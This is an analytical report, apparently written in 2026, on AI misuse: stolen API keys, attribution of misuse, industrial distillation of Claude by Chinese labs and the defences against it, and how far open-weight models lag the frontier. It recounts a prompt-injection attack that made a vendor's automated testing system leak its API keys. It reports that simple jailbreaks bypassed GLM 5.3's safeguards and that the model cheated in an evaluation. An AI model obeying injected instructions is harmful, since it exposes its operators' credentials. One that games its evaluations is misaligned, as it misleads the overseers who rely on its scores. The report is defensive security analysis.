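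Anthropic now looks for signs that accounts belong to a reseller's network and tries to identify the organisation using them, instead of banning each account separately. It can also require suspected resellers to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This makes a pool of accounts more expensive to run, though criminals can defeat identity checks. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking crime group, had automated passing such checks to open accounts at online exchanges and marketplaces.

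### Stolen API keys

An attacker who uses a stolen API key gets free computing and makes an innocent customer look responsible, because the lab's logs record the attack under that customer's account.

One of the ShinyHunters suspects spent about three weeks using a key stolen from a company the criminals had broken into. The suspect used it to break into a French retail chain, carry out further attacks on a non-profit organisation, and work on an online shop for stolen payment cards. A lab that looked only at the account name would have linked all of this to the company whose key was stolen.

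The French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties used only stolen keys for a month. The activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys their owners had left exposed, checked which ones worked, and rotated between them. The activist's requests blended in with the owners' requests, and no single key was used for the whole campaign.

In every ShinyHunters case, the keys came from customers' systems, and the attackers did not get into Anthropic's. A lab should therefore ask whether the customer recognises the requests before blaming it. The customer can compare its program's records with the lab's, and any requests missing from its records probably came from the thief. Cancelling the stolen key immediately ends access through it, but doesn't identify the thief, who may have other keys.

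### A crime group that wanted an unreleased model

Before it turned to AI companies, GTG-50020 broke into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The group then hid malicious instructions in what it sent to an AI vendor's automated testing system. The system followed them and revealed the credentials it held, including working API keys for several AI providers. The group switched to using the vendor's keys to run its attacks, and continued to attack the vendor and unrelated targets. It attacked about thirty AI companies from the same infrastructure in about four days, repeating one successful method with small changes for each.

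Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that the company hadn't yet released, and none of them worked.

Anthropic classes the group as financially motivated. The group's history also suggests this motive, and access to an unreleased American model would be valuable to a criminal and easy to sell. An investigator who saw only those four days might have suspected a state with its own AI programme, which would also have an obvious use for the model.

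The case also matters for a lab's budget because the group targeted vendors and testers who might already have permission to use the model, rather than trying to copy a weights file. A lab could secure its weights perfectly and still lose control of an unreleased model through a partner's badly protected key.

### What outsiders can check

Kevin Beaumont and others objected that Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 had no indicators of compromise. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who expected domain names, digital fingerprints of malicious files, and the names of the attackers' tools. djnn found none of these and complained that little of the report was verifiable. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) compares the report with the detailed indicators that government agencies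 had recently published for another Chinese espionage campaign.

Sharing indicators privately helps the partners who receive them, but the critics were right that everyone else has to trust Anthropic's account of the campaign and who was behind it.

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* is a convenient summary for defenders but adds no new evidence about the attackers' identity. It matches the campaign to 26 techniques, but all 26 cite the same source for what the attackers did, so the entry isn't independent confirmation. It attributes the campaign to a group with a "likely" link to China, which is weaker than Anthropic's wording. In the earlier odds calculation, the entry would be the repeated clue that leaves the probability at 80%.

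Anthropic published more in September 2026. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts mostly applauded the report and that, unlike a similar one from OpenAI, it included indicators defenders could use. For several groups, these include the internet addresses they worked from. The account of the Changsha students, however, has no list of indicators, so outsiders have much less to test in the case where Anthropic came closest to naming individuals.

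Outsiders could check some of what Anthropic reported about GTG-20006. Microsoft had already published four domains, six internet addresses and two file fingerprints from the hotel campaign. ReversingLabs, a security company, matched the group's malware to samples it had identified weeks before Anthropic's report. It had received five versions of one program in 25 days, each with a different fingerprint. That fits Anthropic's description of agents rebuilding malware whenever a security product detected it, but ReversingLabs says it can't tell from its data whether AI did the rebuilding.

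Five versions in 25 days also means a published fingerprint could be out of date within a week. Other traces, such as the attackers' servers and the program's behavior, may stay useful longer.

Even good indicators only let a defender confirm that an attack happened and connect it to other attacks. Somebody still has to connect those attacks to a person or a state. A lab also has reasons to withhold some details, because attackers read these reports and change whatever gave them away. In Martin's article, David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, says companies will stop disclosing misuse unless somebody rewards or requires disclosure, because press coverage tends to blame the company that found the problem.

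A reasonable compromise is to publish the indicators after the lab has shut the operation down and warned the victims. The lab can also state separately how confident it is about which accounts are linked, who ran them and who sponsored the operation.

### After weight theft

A thief who runs stolen weights on private computers leaves the lab no payments, logins or requests to examine. The lab has evidence only from the theft itself. If it noticed the theft and still has the logs, it can study how the intruder got in and where the data went.

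Investigators can still study the attacks that follow. Microsoft tied the hotel campaign to Midnight Blizzard through the group's phishing methods, its way of copying email and its choice of victims. Much of that evidence would exist even if the group had used a private model. Evidence from victims can even suggest that the attackers used AI. The Stack reports that Volexity, another security company, concluded with high confidence that a suspected Chinese group used language models. Volexity based its conclusion on the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the wide variety of its campaigns.

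These hints suggest that some model was involved but don't identify which one. Investigators might correctly blame a spy agency for a series of break-ins and never discover that it was using weights stolen from an American lab. Graham warned the U.S. House of Representatives that attacks using models China trains for itself would be much harder to detect and deter. The same would be true of attacks using a stolen copy.

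### What a lab can do with an attribution

To ban a set of accounts, a lab only has to show that they belong together and that somebody is misusing them. If it also knows who runs them, it can ban the whole organisation. In the Central African case, Anthropic removed both the account and the organisation behind it. When it shut down a network of fraudulent dating apps, it also banned accounts belonging to the operator's employees. An organisation-wide ban is harder to evade than a ban on a single account, but a mistake could cut off hundreds of innocent people, so the lab should demand stronger evidence first.

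A lab can warn victims once it has identified them, even if it doesn't yet know who attacked them. Anthropic notified organisations in the GTG-1002 case during its ten-day investigation, and other labs shouldn't wait for a finished attribution either. Knowing who the attacker is still helps a victim decide what to do next. A company facing an extortion group should prepare for a ransom demand, while one facing a spy service should search for hidden access that the service may hope to keep for years.

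Only governments can impose sanctions, and they usually need to know who sponsored an attack first. In April 2021 the US government publicly blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, for the SolarWinds break-ins, a large espionage campaign against government agencies and companies. It announced sanctions on Russia the same day. A lab can contribute evidence to such a decision, but it rarely has the intercepted messages or human sources that a government can use to confirm a sponsor.

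A prosecutor needs a named suspect, evidence that a court will accept and, in practice, police who can reach the suspect. China and Russia don't extradite their own citizens, so charges against the Changsha students or the Russian spies would mainly restrict where they could travel. Criminals who live in countries that cooperate with the victims' police are easier to arrest. Cases can take years, so a lab that normally deletes conversations after 30 days has to preserve the relevant records as soon as it suspects an attack.

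## Copying a model's abilities through its accounts

Some of the people who misuse accounts work for other AI companies. They use the accounts for distillation, which means training their own models on the answers they collect. This gives them part of what they would get by stealing the weights, without breaking in.

### Teachers and students

In distillation, a *student* model learns from the answers of a *teacher* model. The student's developer sends the teacher many tasks, saves the answers, and trains the student to give similar ones. The training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to choose the same word as the teacher at each point in an answer. With enough examples, the student also gets better at tasks that weren't among them. The developer can then have the student try new tasks and the teacher grade its attempts. Anthropic found both Zhipu and Xiaomi using Claude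 as a grader.

Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the big AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. Google's fast Gemini Flash models, for example, are distilled from its larger Gemini models. Academics also distil company models in their research. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a developer copies another company's model covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission, typically through networks of fake accounts.

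Today's models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this *reasoning* is more useful to a distiller than the answer. Suppose an agent repairs a program by changing three lines. The answer contains only those lines, while the reasoning also includes the files the agent suspected, the tests it ran and the two explanations it ruled out. A student trained on the reasoning can therefore learn how to look for the next fault as well as how to fix this one.

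*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and that those that learned from the teacher model's exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries of it. Companies therefore have a commercial and a security reason to show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

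### A distilled copy and a stolen one

Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to test, while a distiller gets an imperfect copy of only the abilities used in the collected answers. The distiller also needs a good model to start from and the computers and engineers to train it. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly Chinese groups of industrial-scale distillation, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he claimed only that the resulting products appear to match American ones "on select benchmarks", in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

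Keeping a model from the public also protects it from distillation, because distillers need to use a model to copy it. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the public. This protection is only partial, because the public Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more classifiers around it, according to ai.rud.is. A distiller with a Fable account can try to copy whatever the classifiers let through.

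In other ways the distiller is better off than the thief, because accounts give access to each new model and can be used for other work. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and to research new model designs. A thief could use stolen weights for the same work, but would have to run them first.

### The scale in 2026

Anthropic first published figures in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages here are calculated from those totals.

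| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

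The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day. The five totals add up to about 190 million, almost 12 times the February figure. Some of that increase may come from better detection.

The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Anthropic could confirm only that Moonshot saved some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected.

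Still, a distiller needs far fewer than 151 million examples. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August Risk Report defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and uses them to make a student model clearly better at coding, hacking or biology tasks. Xiaomi's campaign, the smallest of the five, had 40 times that many exchanges, although one transcript of a long task can contain many exchanges.

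### What the US agencies allege

The US government made its most detailed accusation in an advisory on Chinese distillation, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. They also say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs leaves out the value of the data the company took.

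Anthropic's list includes five of the six companies the agencies name, all except StepFun. Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies don't name. The overlap gives some support to both lists, but less if the agencies relied on records from Anthropic and other American labs.

At least one detail in the advisory must be wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which was out by mid-2025, and R1 came out at the start of that year. This is a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims about which models were used to train which, though it doesn't refute the broader accusation.

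The agencies believe the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a hedged claim of awareness and doesn't accuse the government of directing the campaigns. A lab should therefore treat them as the work of well-funded companies unless it has its own evidence of a state sponsor.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard. It also threatened countermeasures if the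 US acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run *Global Times*.

Anthropic's earlier accusation against Alibaba got a similar reception in June. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in a *Global Times* article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Alibaba had not replied by the time of publication. They quoted Tian Feng as saying that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which is now among the accused.

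The ministry and Tian are right about the technique. But Google owns the models it distils into Gemini Flash, and neither the ministry nor Tian explained the thousands of accounts with false identities. The companies have not yet shown where their training data came from, which could answer that part of the accusation.

### Do dangerous abilities come across?

The security case against distillation depends on two claims, that the student acquires the teacher's dangerous abilities and that it lacks the teacher's safeguards.

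Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help people do dangerous things in biology and hacking even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about either. The explanation is that general reasoning helps with nearly every task. Anthropic published no figures with this claim, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on a well-guarded model's harmless-looking answers can make the open model more dangerous, and that the effect increases with more data and a more capable guarded model. Data from only related fields, such as general science, had much less effect, which counts against Anthropic's claim that the subject of the data hardly matters.

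Both findings could be right if hacking and biology depend on different things. Breaking into a computer is close to ordinary programming, so a student that learns to find faults in code will probably get better at finding exploitable ones. Dangerous biology depends more on specialised facts, which a student can't work out by reasoning if they were missing from its training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed texts on dual-use biology from a model's original training data. The model then resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach it the subject. That experiment didn't involve distillation, but it suggests that a student's original training matters a great deal in biology.

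A lab should therefore worry more about distillers copying its model's hacking abilities than its abilities in biology, at least until someone publishes a direct comparison. It still can't ignore biology, because the student model's developer may not have filtered biological material out of the training data.

### Do the safeguards?

A student model doesn't inherit the teacher's classifiers, identity checks or bans, because those are part of the teacher's service and the student runs elsewhere. The student could learn to refuse requests from examples of the teacher refusing, but a developer who wants a student that writes good code has little reason to collect those examples and can delete any that turn up.

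The student's developer can also add safeguards. In February, Anthropic said that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that companies had released such models without equally strong safeguards. The October claim is easier to defend because it describes what developers have done and doesn't treat weaker safeguards as inevitable.

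Models that were not distilled can also lose their safeguards. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, early 2025) found that the guardrails of DeepSeek's R1 were easy to remove, but so were those of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that customers could retrain at the time. These companies can withdraw a retraining service if customers abuse it, but nobody can recall a distilled model's weights once its developer has published them. The lack of safeguards therefore comes more from publishing the weights than from distillation. A distilled model that its developer kept on its own servers, behind good classifiers, would pose much less risk of misuse.

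### How much of the progress is the students' own

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it only "part of the reason" for their rapid progress. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much of that progress came from distillation.

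To measure how much a student model gains from a teacher's answers, a researcher would have to train the same student twice, once with the collected answers and once with the best data its developer could otherwise get. In an invented example, the student scores 50 on a hacking test before training, 70 after training with the teacher's answers, and 65 after training with the alternative data. The teacher's answers therefore added five points. An American lab that attributed all 20 points to copying would overstate both its loss and the benefit of preventing it.

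The best public evidence that distillation matters is how much effort so many companies put into it. Alibaba would hardly send Claude up to three million requests in a day if the answers were worthless to it. But copying answers may simply be cheaper than producing similar ones, in which case a company that lost access would spend more and reach similar abilities somewhat later. For a lab deciding how much to spend on preventing distillation, the relevant harm is what the copied abilities cause before the company could have developed them itself, plus the harm from any abilities it would never have developed alone.

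### Defences

The most direct defence is to make the answers less useful for training. Claude shows customers a summary of its reasoning. On Fable 5, a smaller model also rewrites many of the comments the agent makes between tool calls, according to ai.rud.is.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but it also leaves customers less able to stop an agent before it deletes something. O'Shei argues that customers need the full reasoning to supervise their own agents, because an agent's mistakes often show up there first. A fair compromise might be to give verified customers more of the reasoning.

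As a second defence, classifiers trained to recognise extraction block suspicious requests, and Anthropic bans the accounts behind them when it is confident the purpose is extraction. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the classifiers' false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but says that a customer whose honest request is blocked may still have to pay for it.

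Identity checks and action against whole organisations target the accounts themselves, and are necessary because banning one pool of accounts at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and comparing records between AI companies, cloud providers and resellers. Comparing records is particularly useful against a distiller who spreads requests over several companies so that none sees the whole campaign.

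The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers whom the company wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way to know. That is a serious problem for a model that people use to write software or check medical information. Blocking the request is better, because an honest customer would notice and could complain.

### What the defences have achieved

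Anthropic tested its defences by training models on real Claude transcripts and measuring how much the models improved. They gained clearly less on coding and hacking tests when the defences were in place, ai.rud.is reports. The results in biology were mixed. In August the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

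Two months later, Anthropic said early evidence showed that distillers were collecting around 90 to 99% less data. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, gives the same range as a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning. OpenAI reports a similar improvement in its internal tests, where attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei.

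These are large reductions, but the campaigns were large to begin with. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 99%, about 1.5 million would remain. Even if each transcript took 100 exchanges, that would make 15,000 transcripts, still above Anthropic's threshold for volume. At OpenAI's 0.2% success rate, a distiller would need about five million attempts for 10,000 successes, and Alibaba at its peak could have sent that many requests to Claude in two days.

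An average success rate can also make defences look stronger than they are, since a distiller who finds one method that works will stop using the others. But millions of failed attempts would give the classifiers plenty to detect. A lab should therefore judge its defences mainly as Anthropic did in August, by training a student model on the outputs that still get through and testing what it can do. The amount of data lost is a useful warning sign between those tests.

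### Where Zhipu went instead

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from Zhipu's preparations for its GLM 5.3 model. To teach the model hacking skills, Zhipu's researchers made practice problems from public collections of software flaws and looked for a strong teacher model to solve them. Anthropic says they tried Fable first and gave up because its cyber safeguards made the answers too poor. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The other lab's model solved the problems, and Opus 4.6 mostly graded its answers.

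Fable's safeguards benefit the public by the difference between what Zhipu could have learned from Fable and what it learned from the models it used instead. Suppose Fable would have raised the student's score on a hacking test by 20 points and the substitutes raised it by 15 (again invented figures). The safeguards then prevented five points of improvement, and the other 15 came from models with weaker protection, one of them Anthropic's own. If Anthropic counted only the attacks on Fable, it would miss those 15 points, and the safeguards would look like a complete success.

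Labs can do something about both substitutes. If an older model is still good enough to teach or grade, the company should give it the same defences as the newest one or retire it. The rival's model is harder to deal with because Anthropic can't set its safeguards. But Anthropic can warn the rival, which may do more good than improving Fable further.

The case also doesn't show that Fable is safe from distillation in general. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. The abilities they list for Moonshot's campaigns include software engineering and mathematics, which cyber safeguards aren't meant to block. A company that asks Fable for ordinary programming may therefore do much better than Zhipu, which failed when it asked for hacking skills.

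Distillers who lose their accounts might try to steal the weights instead. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August report that it expects theft to become more attractive as customer checks and distillation defences make other ways of copying a model more expensive. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and most companies that can run thousands of fake accounts couldn't break into a well-defended lab, though a state that wanted the same abilities might be able to. A lab that shuts distillers out should therefore recheck its weight security, even if the weights haven't changed.

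## Adjusting for open-weight models close to the frontier

Zhipu announced GLM 5.3 in August 2026, spent two weeks testing its safety with selected security partners, and then published the weights. Anyone can now download a model with strong hacking skills, so an attacker gains less than before from having an account with an American lab or stealing its weights. To estimate how much less, a lab needs to know how far open models are behind its own.

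### Measuring the lag

*Capability lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers calculate it by finding when a closed model first scored as high on a test as the open model did. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

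An open model's lag is shortest on the day of its release and then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If nobody published a better open model until 90 days after its release, the lag would reach 154 days and average 109 over those 90 days.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates how far the best open models lag behind the frontier each day. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months on its general index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI counts a near tie as catching up. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open model has to come out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

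The true gap may be larger still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Labs also don't always release their best models, so the comparison can leave out the strongest closed ones.

A lag in months doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is now. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that it measures the gap at one level of ability. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index Raschka used, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. Kimi was only 14 points above Ergo, and closed models had taken about three months to gain those 14 points. Open developers may therefore need much longer than three months to match Fable 5.2.

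### Why the lag depends on the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM 5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, on two kinds of hacking problem. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM 5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM 5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

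Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Suppose an attack has five steps, each as hard as one of these tasks, and a single failure ends it. Opus 5.5 would complete 44% of its attacks (0.85⁵) and Ergo 12% (0.65⁵). Real agents can retry a failed step, so the true ratio would be less extreme.

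The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability, while AISI found the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks. CAISI also found that GLM 5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability, but one from February 2026 in hacking.

In both of those cases the lag was shorter for hacking than for general ability, but Epoch AI's figures show the opposite. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index and four months behind on the general one. The lenient rule behind the four-month figure may explain part of the difference, since the stricter rule gives six months.

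Developers also choose what to train for. Zhipu deliberately taught GLM 5.3 to hack, so a general index is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models.

| Source | Open model | Type of test | Lag |
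|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |
| Raschka | Ergo | General | Almost 6 months at release |
| Epoch AI | The best on each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM 5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
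| AISI | GLM 5.2 | Long simulated attack | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM 5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

Scores can also mislead if a model cheats. The testing company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at some multistage attacks, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in a separate evaluation. A lab that runs its own comparison should read some of the transcripts as well as the scores.

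None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. The lag in biology could be much longer. A developer can leave texts on dangerous biology out of the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* did, and the resulting model could program as well as a closed one while knowing far less about viruses. A lab therefore has to test the best open models directly on biology.

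It isn't clear whether the lag between open-weight models and the frontier is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in 2026. The newsletter Interconnects estimated in July that the lag had fallen from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. But Epoch AI's general average rose from 3 months to 4. A lab could plan for a lag of 3 to 8 months and check whether its decisions would change within that range.

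Only the best open model for each kind of misuse matters to this calculation, so a lab should rank the open models separately for each kind. Mistral published the trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon followed with Ergo, but neither adds much to an attacker's options unless it is better or cheaper than the Chinese models for some kind of misuse.

### Safeguards on a published model

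Anthropic tested GLM 5.3's safeguards in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. Even at 64%, an attacker who made three independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 95% of cases (1 − 0.36³).

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has accused it of copying Claude, so independent results are useful. AISI says safeguards hardly interfered with its tests on open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task but complied when the testers asked again a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without resistance in the joint British and American test.

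Fasano and colleagues add that the techniques that worked on GLM 5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison favours Claude because classifiers helped it, and people can leave those out when they run a downloaded or stolen model. The test is therefore good evidence for offering a dangerous model only through a hosted service, but we can learn little from it about how well Claude's refusals would hold up if someone stole its weights.

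Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data gives more lasting protection in biology, but developers can't do the same for hacking because it overlaps too much with ordinary programming.

A delay before release can help a little. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu used its two-week delay to test and strengthen the controls on GLM 5.3. After release, the company had no control over how people used the model. A lab comparing its own model with an open one should therefore assume that the attacker has already removed the open model's safeguards.

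### Do attackers use open models?

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix can appear in the public source code before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to visit a web page. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that the attacker would still have to set up the page and get people to visit it, so finding the flaw is only one of several steps.

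There is much less evidence of real attacks. Lambert wrote that more than a month after Zhipu published GLM 5.3, there was little public sign that much had changed. He became less comfortable with that judgement soon afterwards, when a wave of serious software flaws came to light, which some people called "Black October". But according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026), researchers found the best-known of those flaws, in the programming language PHP, while using OpenAI and Google models to look for things to repair, so those flaws are not evidence that criminals have moved to open models.

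The lack of reported cases is not good evidence that criminals haven't used GLM 5.3. Nearly all detailed accounts of AI misuse come from companies reporting on their own customers, and nobody writes such reports about a model running on a criminal's machine. If attackers used GLM 5.3 in 30 break-ins, and investigators could identify the model in one case out of 50, there would be about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that they identified it in none of the 30.

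Attackers have reasons to prefer closed models. The best ones are more capable, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are usually more robust and useful even when an open model gets a similar score. They are also convenient, because a criminal with a stolen API key can get a good agent within minutes, at someone else's expense, without having to maintain a server.

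Hardware is another obstacle, though a shrinking one. The machine for Kimi K3 rents for about $28,000 a month, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM 5.3 at 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's size. Attackers can also pay a hosting company for each request to an open model, which is cheap but lets the host see the requests and close the account.

Price probably matters less than privacy to a gang that makes hundreds of thousands of dollars from a break-in. AISI estimated that one run of a long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, stresses the value of running a model privately. Criminals could have teams of agents work through every stage of a break-in without an AI company monitoring them. Groups running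 long campaigns have the most reason to switch to open-weight models, because a ban partway through would set them back more than it would an amateur.

The low prices matter more to people who couldn't otherwise afford many attempts. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports this as one of security researchers' worries about GLM 5.2.

### Discounting account misuse

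For the extortion crew in the earlier example, the lab counted only the losses beyond what the crew could have caused with a free model. It can do the same for each kind of misuse. The lab takes the best open model for the job, removes the safeguards, and gives that model and its own the same tools and tasks. Its analysts then judge how much harm attackers could do with each. The invented figures below show what the results might look like for one year.

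| Misuse | Harm with the lab's agent | Harm with the best open model | Added by the lab's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages and simple malware | $8 million | $8 million | $0 |
| Break-ins at ordinary companies | $8 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Attacks through newly found flaws | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Total | $20 million | $15 million | $5 million |

Open models reduce the harm the lab can prevent by 75% overall, but the reduction differs by row. Taking 75% off every row would overvalue the lab's effort to stop fraud at $2 million a year, when that effort prevents no harm, and undervalue its effort to stop attacks through new flaws at $1 million a year, when that effort prevents $3 million.

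The table assumes that every attacker can and will switch. If half the fraud came from people who would give up when they lost their accounts, banning them would prevent $4 million of it. The discount should therefore be smaller for amateurs, who may not manage to run an open model, than for organised groups.

A state that can steal and run a lab's model can also run a free one, so an open model of equal ability gives it a nearly complete substitute for the stolen one. The lab can't discount the risk from theft as much for a model that is still ahead of the open ones.

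The lab should repeat the comparison whenever someone publishes a much better open model. If the next one raised the figure for newly found flaws from $1 million to $3 million, the lab's agent would add only $3 million of harm in total.

### How long a thief has exclusive use

A stolen model is most valuable while nobody can download one as good. The length of that period depends on three things:

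exclusive use = capability lag − time from release to theft − time to set up

Suppose an open model will match a lab's new model eight months after the lab releases it. A thief who takes the weights two months after release and needs another month to get them running has five months of exclusive use (8 − 2 − 1). If the result of this subtraction is negative, the thief gets no exclusive use.

With a lag of three months, the thief has no lead left (3 − 2 − 1 = 0), because the open model comes out, free to everyone, on the day the stolen copy is ready.

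A theft four months before release adds four months to the thief's exclusive use. The thief then has 11 months if the lag is eight months (8 + 4 − 1) and six months if the lag is three (3 + 4 − 1). In both cases, even the lab's own customers can't use the model for the first three months.

The published lags give very different answers for a model already on sale.

| Lag | Stolen 2 months after release | Stolen 4 months before release |
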